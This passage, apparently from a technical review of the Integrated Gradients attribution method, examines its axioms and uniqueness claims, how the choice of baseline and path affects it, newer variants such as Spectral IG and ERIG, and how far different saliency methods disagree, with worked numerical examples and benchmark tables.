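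This last condition can fail. For max(x₁, x₂), every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has x₁ = x₂, where neither partial derivative exists. Software will still return attributions, but they depend on how the network computes the maximum. If the derivative of ReLU at zero is set to 0, as is usual, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives (0, 1), whereas ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0).

Near the ridge, IG is defined but unstable. It gives (1, 0) at (1, 0.999) and (0, 1) at (0.999, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* confirms that IG can be this sensitive to small changes in the input when a network contains ReLU or max functions. If the network's gradient changes gradually, the attributions do too.

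Lerma and Lucas also found that symmetry doesn't require a straight path. The axiom applies only to features whose values are equal in both the input and the baseline. Those features must change together along the path, but the path can curve when features have different values. They give a formula for a curve that bends more as the values differ more. For the function x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), IG attributes 0.25 to each feature, while their curve gives about 0.23 and 0.27. When the values are far apart, the formula can make the path double back, which they didn't intend, but a gentler bend avoids this.

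They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line. Still, it shows that symmetry constrains the path only weakly for a photograph. In a greyscale image with 256 brightness levels and a black baseline, pixels of the same brightness must change together, but the axiom doesn't restrict how different levels change relative to one another. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) claims that its method, whose path adapts to the network, also preserves symmetry if symmetric features have equal values at every point of the path.

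The other half of the uniqueness argument has a more serious problem because it relies on Friedman's theorem. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, that theorem assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for image classifiers, because brightening a pixel can lower a class score and attributions must be allowed to be negative. The theorem also concerns averages of monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Without its assumptions, non-monotone paths also satisfy the axioms.

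For example, take the product x₁·x₂ and a path that starts at (0, 0), goes once around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Feature x₁ gets an attribution of −1 and x₂ gets 2. These add up to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁'s attribution is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output in the square. No average of monotone paths can produce these attributions, so the uniqueness claim is false as stated. Two later uniqueness claims, one of them in a paper that Sundararajan co-wrote, had the same flaw.

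### What it takes to single out IG

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* repairs the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. This axiom forbids negative attributions when moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The looping path violates it. The only methods that satisfy the new axiom along with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) are monotone path methods and averages of them. The proof is for functions with continuous derivatives, and the paper extends it to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along corners. The paper leaves open whether the original axioms alone allow anything other than path methods and their averages.

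The repaired theorem still admits Shapley–Shubik and infinitely many other methods. To single out IG, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* adds further requirements, in four different combinations:

| Methods considered | Properties that only IG combines |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
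| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for functions that equal their Taylor series near each point | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change its attribution. This axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. A change of units can give every feature that differs between the two images a baseline value of 0 and an input value of 1. These features then have equal values, so symmetry requires them to change together along the path, and the path must be straight. Shapley–Shubik also satisfies both axioms and is excluded here only because it averages over several paths.

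Proportionality excludes Shapley–Shubik for a different reason. It requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. In the three-input example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 affect S only through their sum, and IG gives them 0.67 and 0.33, while Shapley–Shubik gives them 0.5 each. Setting either input to zero lowers S by 1.0, so equal shares are also reasonable. The paper acknowledges that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs, where one dollar is equivalent to another, than for explaining networks.

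Under symmetric monotonicity, if one network never responds more steeply to feature i than another network does to feature j, then i's attribution per unit of change must not exceed j's.

The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, IG gives x₁ a hundred times as much credit as x₂, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives them equal credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* calls the equal division naive. But here too, the product is zero if either factor is zero.

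IG is therefore unique only for someone who already wants one of these additional properties. The paper similarly concludes that a single best method is unlikely. It notes that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and it uses the additional axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable.

### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

Uniqueness would matter less if completeness and linearity made attributions unhelpful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some common purposes, a user who relies on a complete and linear method may do no better than guessing. Their result covers IG and SHAP, a widely used method derived from Shapley values. Their definition of "linear" differs slightly from the earlier axiom. They require that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution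 equals the one it would get from its own function alone.

The basic problem is already visible with one feature. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, and nothing else about the function matters. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
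| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 (constant) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three functions have the same attribution, but near x = 2 one is flat, one rises and one falls. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output. The first and last functions are identical near x = 2, yet their attributions differ.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general theorem about a user who has to choose between two descriptions of how the output depends on a feature near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". The theorem makes two assumptions:

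- The baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image meets this condition unless the pixel in question is itself nearly black.
- The user can't rule out models that behave in either way near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Under these assumptions, for any two local behaviours, there is a model with the first and a model with the second that have identical attributions. A rule that uses only the attributions cannot distinguish these two models. In the worst case, its rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

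The plain gradient shows perfectly whether the output responds to a very small change in a feature, for any model with a derivative at that point. IG can't show this, because it gives the slope near the black image the same weight as the slope near the photograph.

This result is about the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the functions a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these functions. The result seems to lack a condition, because with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets their requirements, the signs disagree for only about 2 per cent of the functions. The result holds if the baseline values average zero.

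Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and computed attributions for 20 test examples per dataset. To find the correct answers, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

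IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Completeness can't explain the image results, since plain gradients aren't complete and did just as badly. The image tests also covered only a sample of ten individual pixels at a time, whereas people usually read a saliency map by regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how well regions of an IG map predict a classifier's behaviour.

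Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would show whether a model depends on a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. The estimate assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

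*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, describes the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem instead limits what a user can infer from the attributions of IG, which does satisfy completeness and linearity.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones, and supports this with a positive theorem. It also contrasts Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem with its own impossibility result. It argues that the failure of linear attributions on highly non-linear models is unsurprising, and that its own result is more striking because it concerns extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. But the functions in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof are simple too. They assume richness in the range of models that the user can't rule out, not in any one model. *Sum-of-Parts* also objects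 that they offer no clear way forward, but they do propose direct testing.

The attributions in the table above still correctly divide the change in score between the black image and the photograph, but the theorem rules out using them to predict how a slight edit to the photograph would change the score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew a similarly unsupported conclusion from Shapley values, taking values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

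## How much do Integrated Gradients maps depend on the baseline and the path?

Integrated Gradients (IG) divides the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. Changing the baseline changes that difference, while changing the path changes only how IG divides it. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. Their measure, DiffID, is high if inserting the map's top-ranked pixels first raises the class probability quickly and deleting them first lowers it quickly. With the classifier, formula and straight path unchanged, IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

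These scores don't prove that the blurred copy is the right baseline. The test has to replace the pixels it deletes with something, and a map may score well partly because its baseline resembles that replacement.

### Which pixels can a baseline hide?

Because of the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), IG has the same kind of blind spot as RectGrad. With a black baseline, black pixels get exactly zero attribution, even if the classifier detects the object by its darkness.

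Changing the baseline moves the blind spot. Suppose a score rewards darkness:

S = 3 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃

The image has a black, a grey and a white pixel, with values (0, 0.5, 1), so S = 1.5. The gradient is −1 for every pixel.

| Baseline | Baseline values | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0, 0) | (0, −0.5, −1) | −1.5 |
| White | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0 |
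| Random noise, one draw | (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.9, −0.3, −0.4) | 0.2 |
| Blurred copy | (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, −0.2) | 0 |
| Training images with an average of 0.7 | Varies | (0.7, 0.2, −0.3) | 0.6 |

Every row is correct. The white pixel lowers the score by 1 compared with a black pixel, and the black pixel raises it by 1 compared with a white one. Every row also satisfies completeness, so a user cannot choose between them on that basis.

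With a noise baseline, no single color always gets zero attribution, but the map changes with each random draw. A blurred copy keeps the broad light and dark areas, so IG assigns attribution only to the detail that the blur removed. Deep inside a large black object, the blurred copy is also black, so the attributions are close to zero, but they can be larger near the object's edge.

The last row shows Expected Gradients, which averages IG maps over many baselines sampled from the training set. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the baselines. No single colour automatically gets zero attribution, although in a linear score like this one, a pixel that matches the training average still does. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as computationally demanding because it needs many forward and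 backward passes. Some of the sampled photographs may also show the same kind of object as the image under study, and comparing one dog with another, for example, does little to explain why the classifier recognised a dog.

### What if zero does not mean black?

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) exposed a related problem by adding a constant to every input and changing the bias in the network's first layer to cancel it. The new network gives the same output for the same picture, and only the pixel values differ. Kindermans et al. argued that the explanation should stay the same too.

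For example, suppose a network scores a two-pixel image as 2x₁ + x₂, where black is 0 and white is 1. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes black −1 and white 0, and the equivalent network computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 3. The image (1, 0.5) becomes (0, −0.5), and both networks give it a score of 2.5.

| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient × Input | (2, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
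| IG, baseline value 0 | (2, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| IG, black baseline | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

IG passes the input-shift test for any network if the baseline shifts with the data. The shift then cancels in the difference between image and baseline, and the gradients at corresponding points of the path are equal. An average training image shifts automatically, and so do baselines sampled from the training set. A blurred copy of the image also does if every pixel shifts by the same amount. If the shift is a pattern such as a checkerboard, blurring smooths the pattern, so the baseline no longer shifts with the image.

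So the experiment is an objection to defining the baseline as a number instead of an image. Someone who keeps the value 0 after the shift has switched from a black baseline to a white one, and the new map is correct for the white baseline. The same mistake is easy to make with ImageNet classifiers that take rescaled pixels, where an array of zeros is a mid-grey image. But shifting the baseline with the data only preserves the user's original choice and doesn't justify choosing black.

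### Why does a straight path collect noise?

The straight path from a black image to a photograph consists of darkened versions of the photograph. If the baseline is another photograph, the images in between look like double exposures. Training on ordinary photographs does little to ensure that a classifier's gradients are sensible for such images, but IG gives these gradients the same weight as those close to the actual photograph.

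The model's output may also hardly change along much of the path. Myana and colleagues tracked this output for 100 ImageNet photographs. On average, it was flat near the baseline, rose rapidly, then levelled off before the path reached the photograph.

To see why flat stretches matter, suppose that the class probability at point α of the path is

p(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − 20α))

About 91 per cent of the rise happens between α = 0.15 and α = 0.45. If the gradients have equally strong random errors all along the path, the other 70 per cent of the path contributes 70 per cent of the error variance but only 9 per cent of the rise.

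Gradients can be nonzero on a stretch of the path where the output doesn't change. The pixels' contributions over that stretch must sum to zero, but individual pixels can still gain or lose attribution. Completeness doesn't reveal this noise because it constrains only the sum of the attributions.

IG handles saturation by adding up gradients along the whole path, so it includes gradients from stretches where the score stayed flat as well as from the stretch where it rose. Researchers have tried to reduce this drawback by changing the path, weighting some points on it more heavily, or dividing each change in output among the pixels differently.

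### Paths that bend

Blur-IG starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, which changes both the baseline and the path. The attributions are still complete, but they add up to the difference between the scores of the sharp and blurred images. In Kim and colleagues' example of a water tower photograph, Blur-IG put most of the attribution on the tower's outline, as one would expect from a path on which the edges change the most.

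Guided IG usually keeps the black baseline. At each step it changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients, which steers the path away from regions where the output changes sharply. Myana and colleagues object that this can discard useful information along with the noise. The path must be computed step by step because each point depends on the gradient at the previous one. In their timings, a step of Guided IG took 31.7 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 for IG. The path also depends on the network, so the path for a sum of two networks can differ from the path for either one, and Guided IG loses the linearity of IG.

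Spectral IG chooses its path from the image and the baseline alone. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between the two as a table of numbers and splits it by singular value decomposition:

Δ = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a simple pattern, made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers, and σ is its strength. In photographs, the strongest patterns tend to hold the broad structure and the weakest ones the fine texture. The straight path brings in all the patterns at the same rate, whereas Spectral IG brings in the strong ones first. Pattern i starts to grow at

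α = (1 − ω)·(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and reaches full strength when α has increased by another ω. With ω = 1 this is ordinary IG. Kim and colleagues mostly use ω = 0.4.

A made-up four-pixel image shows what the path does. The bottom right pixel is black (0), the other three are white (1), and the baseline is black. The two patterns have strengths of 1.62 and 0.62.

| α | Top left | Top right and bottom left | Bottom right |
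|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top left pixel becomes brighter than white before it settles at 1, so the path can pass through images that no camera could produce. The black pixel brightens and then darkens again, so it can receive an attribution. If the score is the product of the top left and bottom right pixels, IG gives both zero, while Spectral IG gives about 0.22 and −0.22. The negative value is informative, since only the black pixel makes the product zero. But it violates non-decreasing positivity, because moving a pixel towards its value in the image never lowers the score.

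Spectral IG satisfies completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance, as does any path method whose path doesn't depend on the network. Kim and colleagues say that it also keeps IG's symmetry guarantee, but they prove a different kind of symmetry, in which mirroring the image and the baseline mirrors the map if mirroring an image never changes the classifier's output. Spectral IG violates IG's original symmetry axiom. For example, when the output is the product of the top left and top right pixels, which are interchangeable and both white, IG gives them 0.5 each and Spectral IG gives them about 0.28 and 0.72.

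### How well do the bent paths perform?

Kim and colleagues compared ten methods on ImageNet and two smaller collections, of pets and of flowers. They used 200 steps for most of the path methods, and a black baseline unless the method defines its own. Their DiffID scores for ImageNet include these:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
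| Blur-IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Blur-IG scored highest on pets with ResNet18. For flowers with VGG16, the gain over IG was small, from 0.318 to 0.322. The brightest point of the map also fell on the object most often with Spectral IG, with an average accuracy of 66.9 per cent against 64.8 for Blur-IG. Spectral IG took about 16 per cent longer than IG.

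These gains are better established than the explanation for them. Kim and colleagues argue that fine detail causes erratic gradients if it enters the path too early. They tested this by replacing the singular value decomposition with other ways of going from coarse to fine. A path built from the discrete cosine transform, which sorts an image's content by frequency, had an average DiffID of 0.273 over the nine combinations, slightly worse than the 0.288 for plain IG's straight line. Bringing in the coarse content first is evidently not enough. Spectral IG averaged 0.405, so something about the singular patterns themselves seems to matter.

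Spectral IG's results also depend on ω. On ImageNet with ResNet18, its DiffID fell from 0.342 at ω = 0.5 to 0.230 at ω = 0.6. On text, where the inputs are word embeddings, Spectral IG with the usual ω = 0.4 did worse than IG in three of four tests. Explaining the logit instead of the probability lowered Spectral IG's DiffID by 0.129 on average, more than the gap between Spectral IG and Blur-IG on any of the ImageNet classifiers.

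The baseline comparison from the start of this section included two of the bent paths:

| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG varies least across baselines, as Kim and colleagues point out, but its lead over IG shrinks from 0.189 with the black baseline to 0.010 with the blurred one, and Guided IG beats Spectral IG with the average-colour baseline. Most of the improvement from bending the path could therefore be achieved by keeping the straight path and replacing the black baseline. The main comparison always started IG from black, the baseline with which it performs worst.

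### More weight near the photograph

Path-Sampled IG keeps the straight path and averages IG maps over baselines that lie on it. A baseline at point s uses only the gradients between s and the photograph, so the gradient at α counts only if s is no greater than α. If the baselines are spread evenly along the line, the probability of that is α:

PS-IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

A program can therefore weight each of the usual IG steps by α, with no sampling and no additional gradients. Kamalov and colleagues derive this result for any distribution of baselines.

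They also prove that the method reduces noise if the errors in the gradient are equally strong at every point and unrelated from one point to the next. The variance of an attribution is then proportional to the average squared weight, which is 1 for IG and ∫α² dα = 1/3 for evenly spread baselines. The variance therefore falls by two thirds, although the abstract's wording could suggest one third.

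For the experiment behind this figure, Kamalov and colleagues used three simple functions of three variables, not an image classifier. They added random noise to the functions' gradients and repeated the calculation 1,000 times, which gave variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. The added noise had exactly the properties that the proof assumes, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that gradients in real networks behave this way.

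A smaller variance is also not necessarily an improvement, because the weights shrink the attributions too. For the linear function x₁ + x₂ + x₃, they halve every attribution but reduce the standard deviation of the noise only to 58 per cent of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15 per cent relative to the attributions. Multiplying an ordinary IG map by 0.58 would also cut its variance to a third, but the map would look the same after rescaling.

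Saturation makes this worse. In the flat example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises only on the first half of the path from 0 to 2, where the weights are smallest, so Path-Sampled IG attributes 0.25 to x instead of 1. The method helps if the output changes mainly near the photograph, but in the curves Myana and colleagues measured, the output had usually levelled off before that point.

Path-Sampled IG keeps linearity, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. It loses ordinary completeness because its attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score along the line. Sensitivity(a) can also fail. If a single feature changes and the output rises from 0 to 1.5 halfway along the line, then falls to 1, the average is 1, which equals the final score, so the feature gets zero attribution. With a black starting point, black pixels still get zero attribution because every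 sampled baseline is black there.

### Dividing each step by squared gradients

IDGI and Entropy-Regularized IG (ERIG) usually follow the straight path too, but they directly divide each change in the output among the pixels. If the output changes by δF from one point on the path to the next, pixel i receives wᵢ · δF. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1, which guarantees completeness. In IDGI, each weight is proportional to the squared gradient, so a pixel with a tenth of another's gradient receives a hundredth as much.

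IDGI's formula omits the difference between the image and the baseline. A black pixel can therefore get credit with a black baseline, where IG would give it none, but the attribution no longer measures what a change in that pixel contributed. For x₁ + x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 0), IG gives (1, 0) and IDGI gives (0.5, 0.5), although x₂ never changed. For x₁ − x₂, going from (0, 0) to (3, 1), IG gives (3, −1) and IDGI gives (1, 1), so x₂ gets positive credit even though its change lowered the output.

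ERIG, the method of Myana and colleagues, uses the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of pixel i. These are the most even weights possible for a given level of average squared gradient. A large τ makes the shares nearly equal, and a small one gives almost everything to the pixel with the largest gradient. For gradients of (2, 1, 0), IDGI's weights are (0.80, 0.20, 0), and ERIG's with τ = 3, its usual setting, are (0.61, 0.23, 0.16). The last pixel has no influence at all but still gets 16 per cent, so ERIG violates Sensitivity(b).

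Myana and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the map can change when the image changes slightly. The part of this limit that comes from changes in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. But a larger τ stabilises the weights by making them more equal, so they depend less on the gradient. If no gradient in an image exceeds 0.1, then with τ = 3 the largest weight is at most 0.34 per cent greater than the smallest. Each step still ranks the pixels by their squared gradients, but the map is almost uniform before rescaling.

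Myana and colleagues tested ERIG on six ImageNet classifiers against IG, Blur-IG, Guided IG, IDGI and SmoothGrad. Some of the ResNet101 results are below. Insertion measures how fast the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are restored in the order given by the map, and overlap compares the map with an outline of the object. Max sensitivity is the largest change in the map under small random perturbations, and relative sensitivity also accounts for the size of the map. Higher is better for insertion and overlap, and lower is better for the two sensitivity measures.

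| Method | Insertion | Overlap | Max sensitivity | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| Blur-IG | 0.310 | 0.064 | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.045 | 0.372 | 88.4 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 0.00009 | 1.07 |

ERIG ranks pixels about as well as IDGI. Its average lead over the strongest competing method was 0.44 per cent across three ranking tests and all six classifiers. Much of its apparently enormous gain in stability comes from the scale of the numbers. ERIG beat the next-best method by a factor of about 30 to 200 on max sensitivity, depending on the classifier, but by a factor of only 1.4 to 13 on relative sensitivity. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on pets, ERIG had the worst relative sensitivity of the six methods.

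The same caution applies to the paper's noise measure, the negative logarithm of the estimated noise variance. Dividing every value in a map by 1,000 raises this measure by 6 without changing the picture. ERIG led by between 6.7 and 10.5 on it. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not adjusted for scale and advise using it with other tests.

The overlap score is an average over 19 brightness thresholds, taken after rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1. This penalises a map with a few extreme values, such as IDGI's, even if those values are on the object. A variant of ERIG that restores the sign of each gradient raised the overlap on all six classifiers but lowered the insertion score on all six. Apparently, the background gradients often change sign along the path and cancel, and some of the pixels where this happens still affect the output.

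### How do the repairs compare?

All of these methods are implementation invariant, because they use only gradients and outputs. They differ in other respects:

| Method | What it changes | Complete | Linear | Sensitivity(b) | Zero for pixels that match the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected Gradients | Baseline | For the average baseline score | Yes | Yes | Only if they match every baseline |
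| Blur-IG | Baseline and path | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Guided IG | Path | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spectral IG | Path | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Path-Sampled IG | Weight of each point | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IDGI | Division of each step | Yes | No | Yes | Not always |
| ERIG | Division of each step | Yes | No | No | Not always |

The experiments don't yield a ranking of the methods. In each of the three 2026 papers, the researchers compared their own method with rivals that they ran themselves, and none of the papers tests another's new method. The papers also disagree about the older methods. On ImageNet with ResNet18, Kim and colleagues found that Blur-IG scored far better than IG in the pixel-insertion test (0.350 against 0.256). Myana and colleagues found the opposite with ResNet101, where Blur-IG scored 0.310 and IG 0.395. Guided IG did better than IG in Kim and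 colleagues' deletion test but worse in Myana and colleagues'. The classifiers and test details differ, so the conflicting results could both be right, but a method that leads in one paper may not lead in another set-up.

Myana and colleagues also tried twelve baselines with ERIG on two classifiers. Black, white, average colours and a random single colour gave similar results in the ranking tests, within 0.7 per cent of their average on the transformer EVA-02 and within 4 per cent on ResNet101. Noise was less predictable, with normally distributed noise cutting the overlap on EVA-02 from 0.132 to 0.032 but barely changing it on ResNet101. The similarity between plain colours doesn't extend to IG, which, unlike ERIG, multiplies by the distance from the baseline.

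They argue that their comparisons between methods still hold because all the methods share a baseline. Kim and colleagues' scores are a counterexample. The methods in each column of those scores also shared a baseline, yet Spectral IG scored highest with the black image and Guided IG scored highest with the average colour.

### Can a baseline be justified without choosing a comparison?

The general criteria allow too many baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the model's score is near zero, but black, white, grey and noise images may all meet that condition, and completeness holds for all of them. Picking the baseline with the best deletion score makes the result depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, which someone also has to choose.

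*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists zeros, the average input, training samples and specially constructed references as common baselines, and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It treats the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" and asks researchers to report it. Readers can then see which comparison a map is based on, though that comparison may not be relevant to them.

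The choice of baseline is no longer arbitrary once the user has settled on a question. For the network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, a black baseline shows how the light in the photograph contributed to the grade, so it is a poor choice if the important features are dark lesions. A blurred copy shows which fine details contributed, which suits small spots but not a broad discoloration that survives the blur. A doctor is more likely to ask why the network graded this eye as diseased instead of healthy. The natural baseline for that question is a photograph of the same eye when it was healthy, which may not exist. A photograph of someone else's healthy eye has blood vessels in different places, so IG would assign part of the difference in score to the vessels.

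## How far do the methods disagree on the same image?

Two methods can rank the pixels of the same image in almost unrelated orders, even when the classifier and the class stay the same. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared explanations of the classifier ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 photographs. The maps from Integrated Gradients (IG) and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The methods measure different quantities, and even dropping minus signs can scramble the order, so such a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that either map is wrong.

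### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete order of the pixels. In each map, the highest pixel has rank 1 and the lowest has rank n. If d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Top-k overlap looks only at the k highest pixels of each map and gives the share that both maps have in common. A made-up image with four pixels shows how the two measures can diverge:

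| | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Pixel 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pixel 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rank correlation with A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Top-2 overlap with A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The ranks in map B are 2, 1, 4 and 3, so every d² is 1 and ρ is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Map C has a higher rank correlation with A but shares only one of A's two brightest pixels.

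Two unrelated maps share, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k features, where n is the total number of features. This average overlap is 5 per cent for the top 5 per cent of an image's pixels, but 71 per cent for the top five of seven features, one of the settings Krishna and colleagues used for tabular data. They consider top-k measures not meaningful for single pixels, so they compared the gradient maps of photographs by rank correlation.

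### How closely do the maps agree?

Krishna and colleagues also tested plain gradients and Gradient × Input on the photographs and describe the disagreement between the other pairs of gradient methods as similarly high. They used 400 steps for IG and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, more than usually recommended, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from using too few steps or copies.

By contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, had a rank correlation of 0.898. But these two methods scored whole regions of each photograph instead of pixels, which makes agreement easier. Suppose two maps share a pattern that is constant within each region, and each map adds independent noise to every pixel, with nine times the variance of the pattern. Their ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 across pixels, but 1/(1 + 9/900) = 0.99 across averages of 900-pixel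 regions. Gradient maps might therefore agree much better by region, which is how people usually read them.

Some gradient methods do agree closely on other kinds of data. For models that relate brain scans to behaviour, *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports Pearson correlations of at least 0.96 between IG and Gradient × Input, but as low as −0.35 between IG and plain gradient maps. The paper cautions that agreement between two related methods does not show that either is faithful to the model.

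In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on newer image classifiers, including the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven networks from the vision transformer family. They recorded how often each method's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but did not correlate the maps with one another. The difference between two methods' rates is the minimum share of photographs on which they disagree. If the rates differ by 10 percentage points, then on at least 10 per cent of the photographs, one method's brightest pixel is inside the box and the other's is outside.

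| Network | Plain gradient | Gradient × Input | IG | Plain gradient and IG differ on at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82% | 86% | 92% | 10% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65% | 64% | 64% | 1% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 66% | 64% | 90% | 24% |

The methods have similar success rates on ViT-B/16, but each could have succeeded on different photographs, so their maps may still disagree. A random pixel would have landed in the box about 61 per cent of the time. On EfficientViT-B2, IG and Gradient × Input differ on at least 26 per cent of the photographs, so the close match in the brain-scan models doesn't hold for every network.

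No one appears to have published a rank correlation or top-k overlap between RectGrad and IG maps. Neither Krishna et al. nor Nishankar et al. tested RectGrad or Guided Backpropagation. Kim et al. compared RectGrad with IG using pictures and test scores.

### Do the methods answer the same question?

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call methods "local" if they measure the effect of a small change, as plain gradients do, and "global" if they measure contributions, as Gradient × Input and IG do.

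Their example is a model that predicts the total value of two investments after ten years:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

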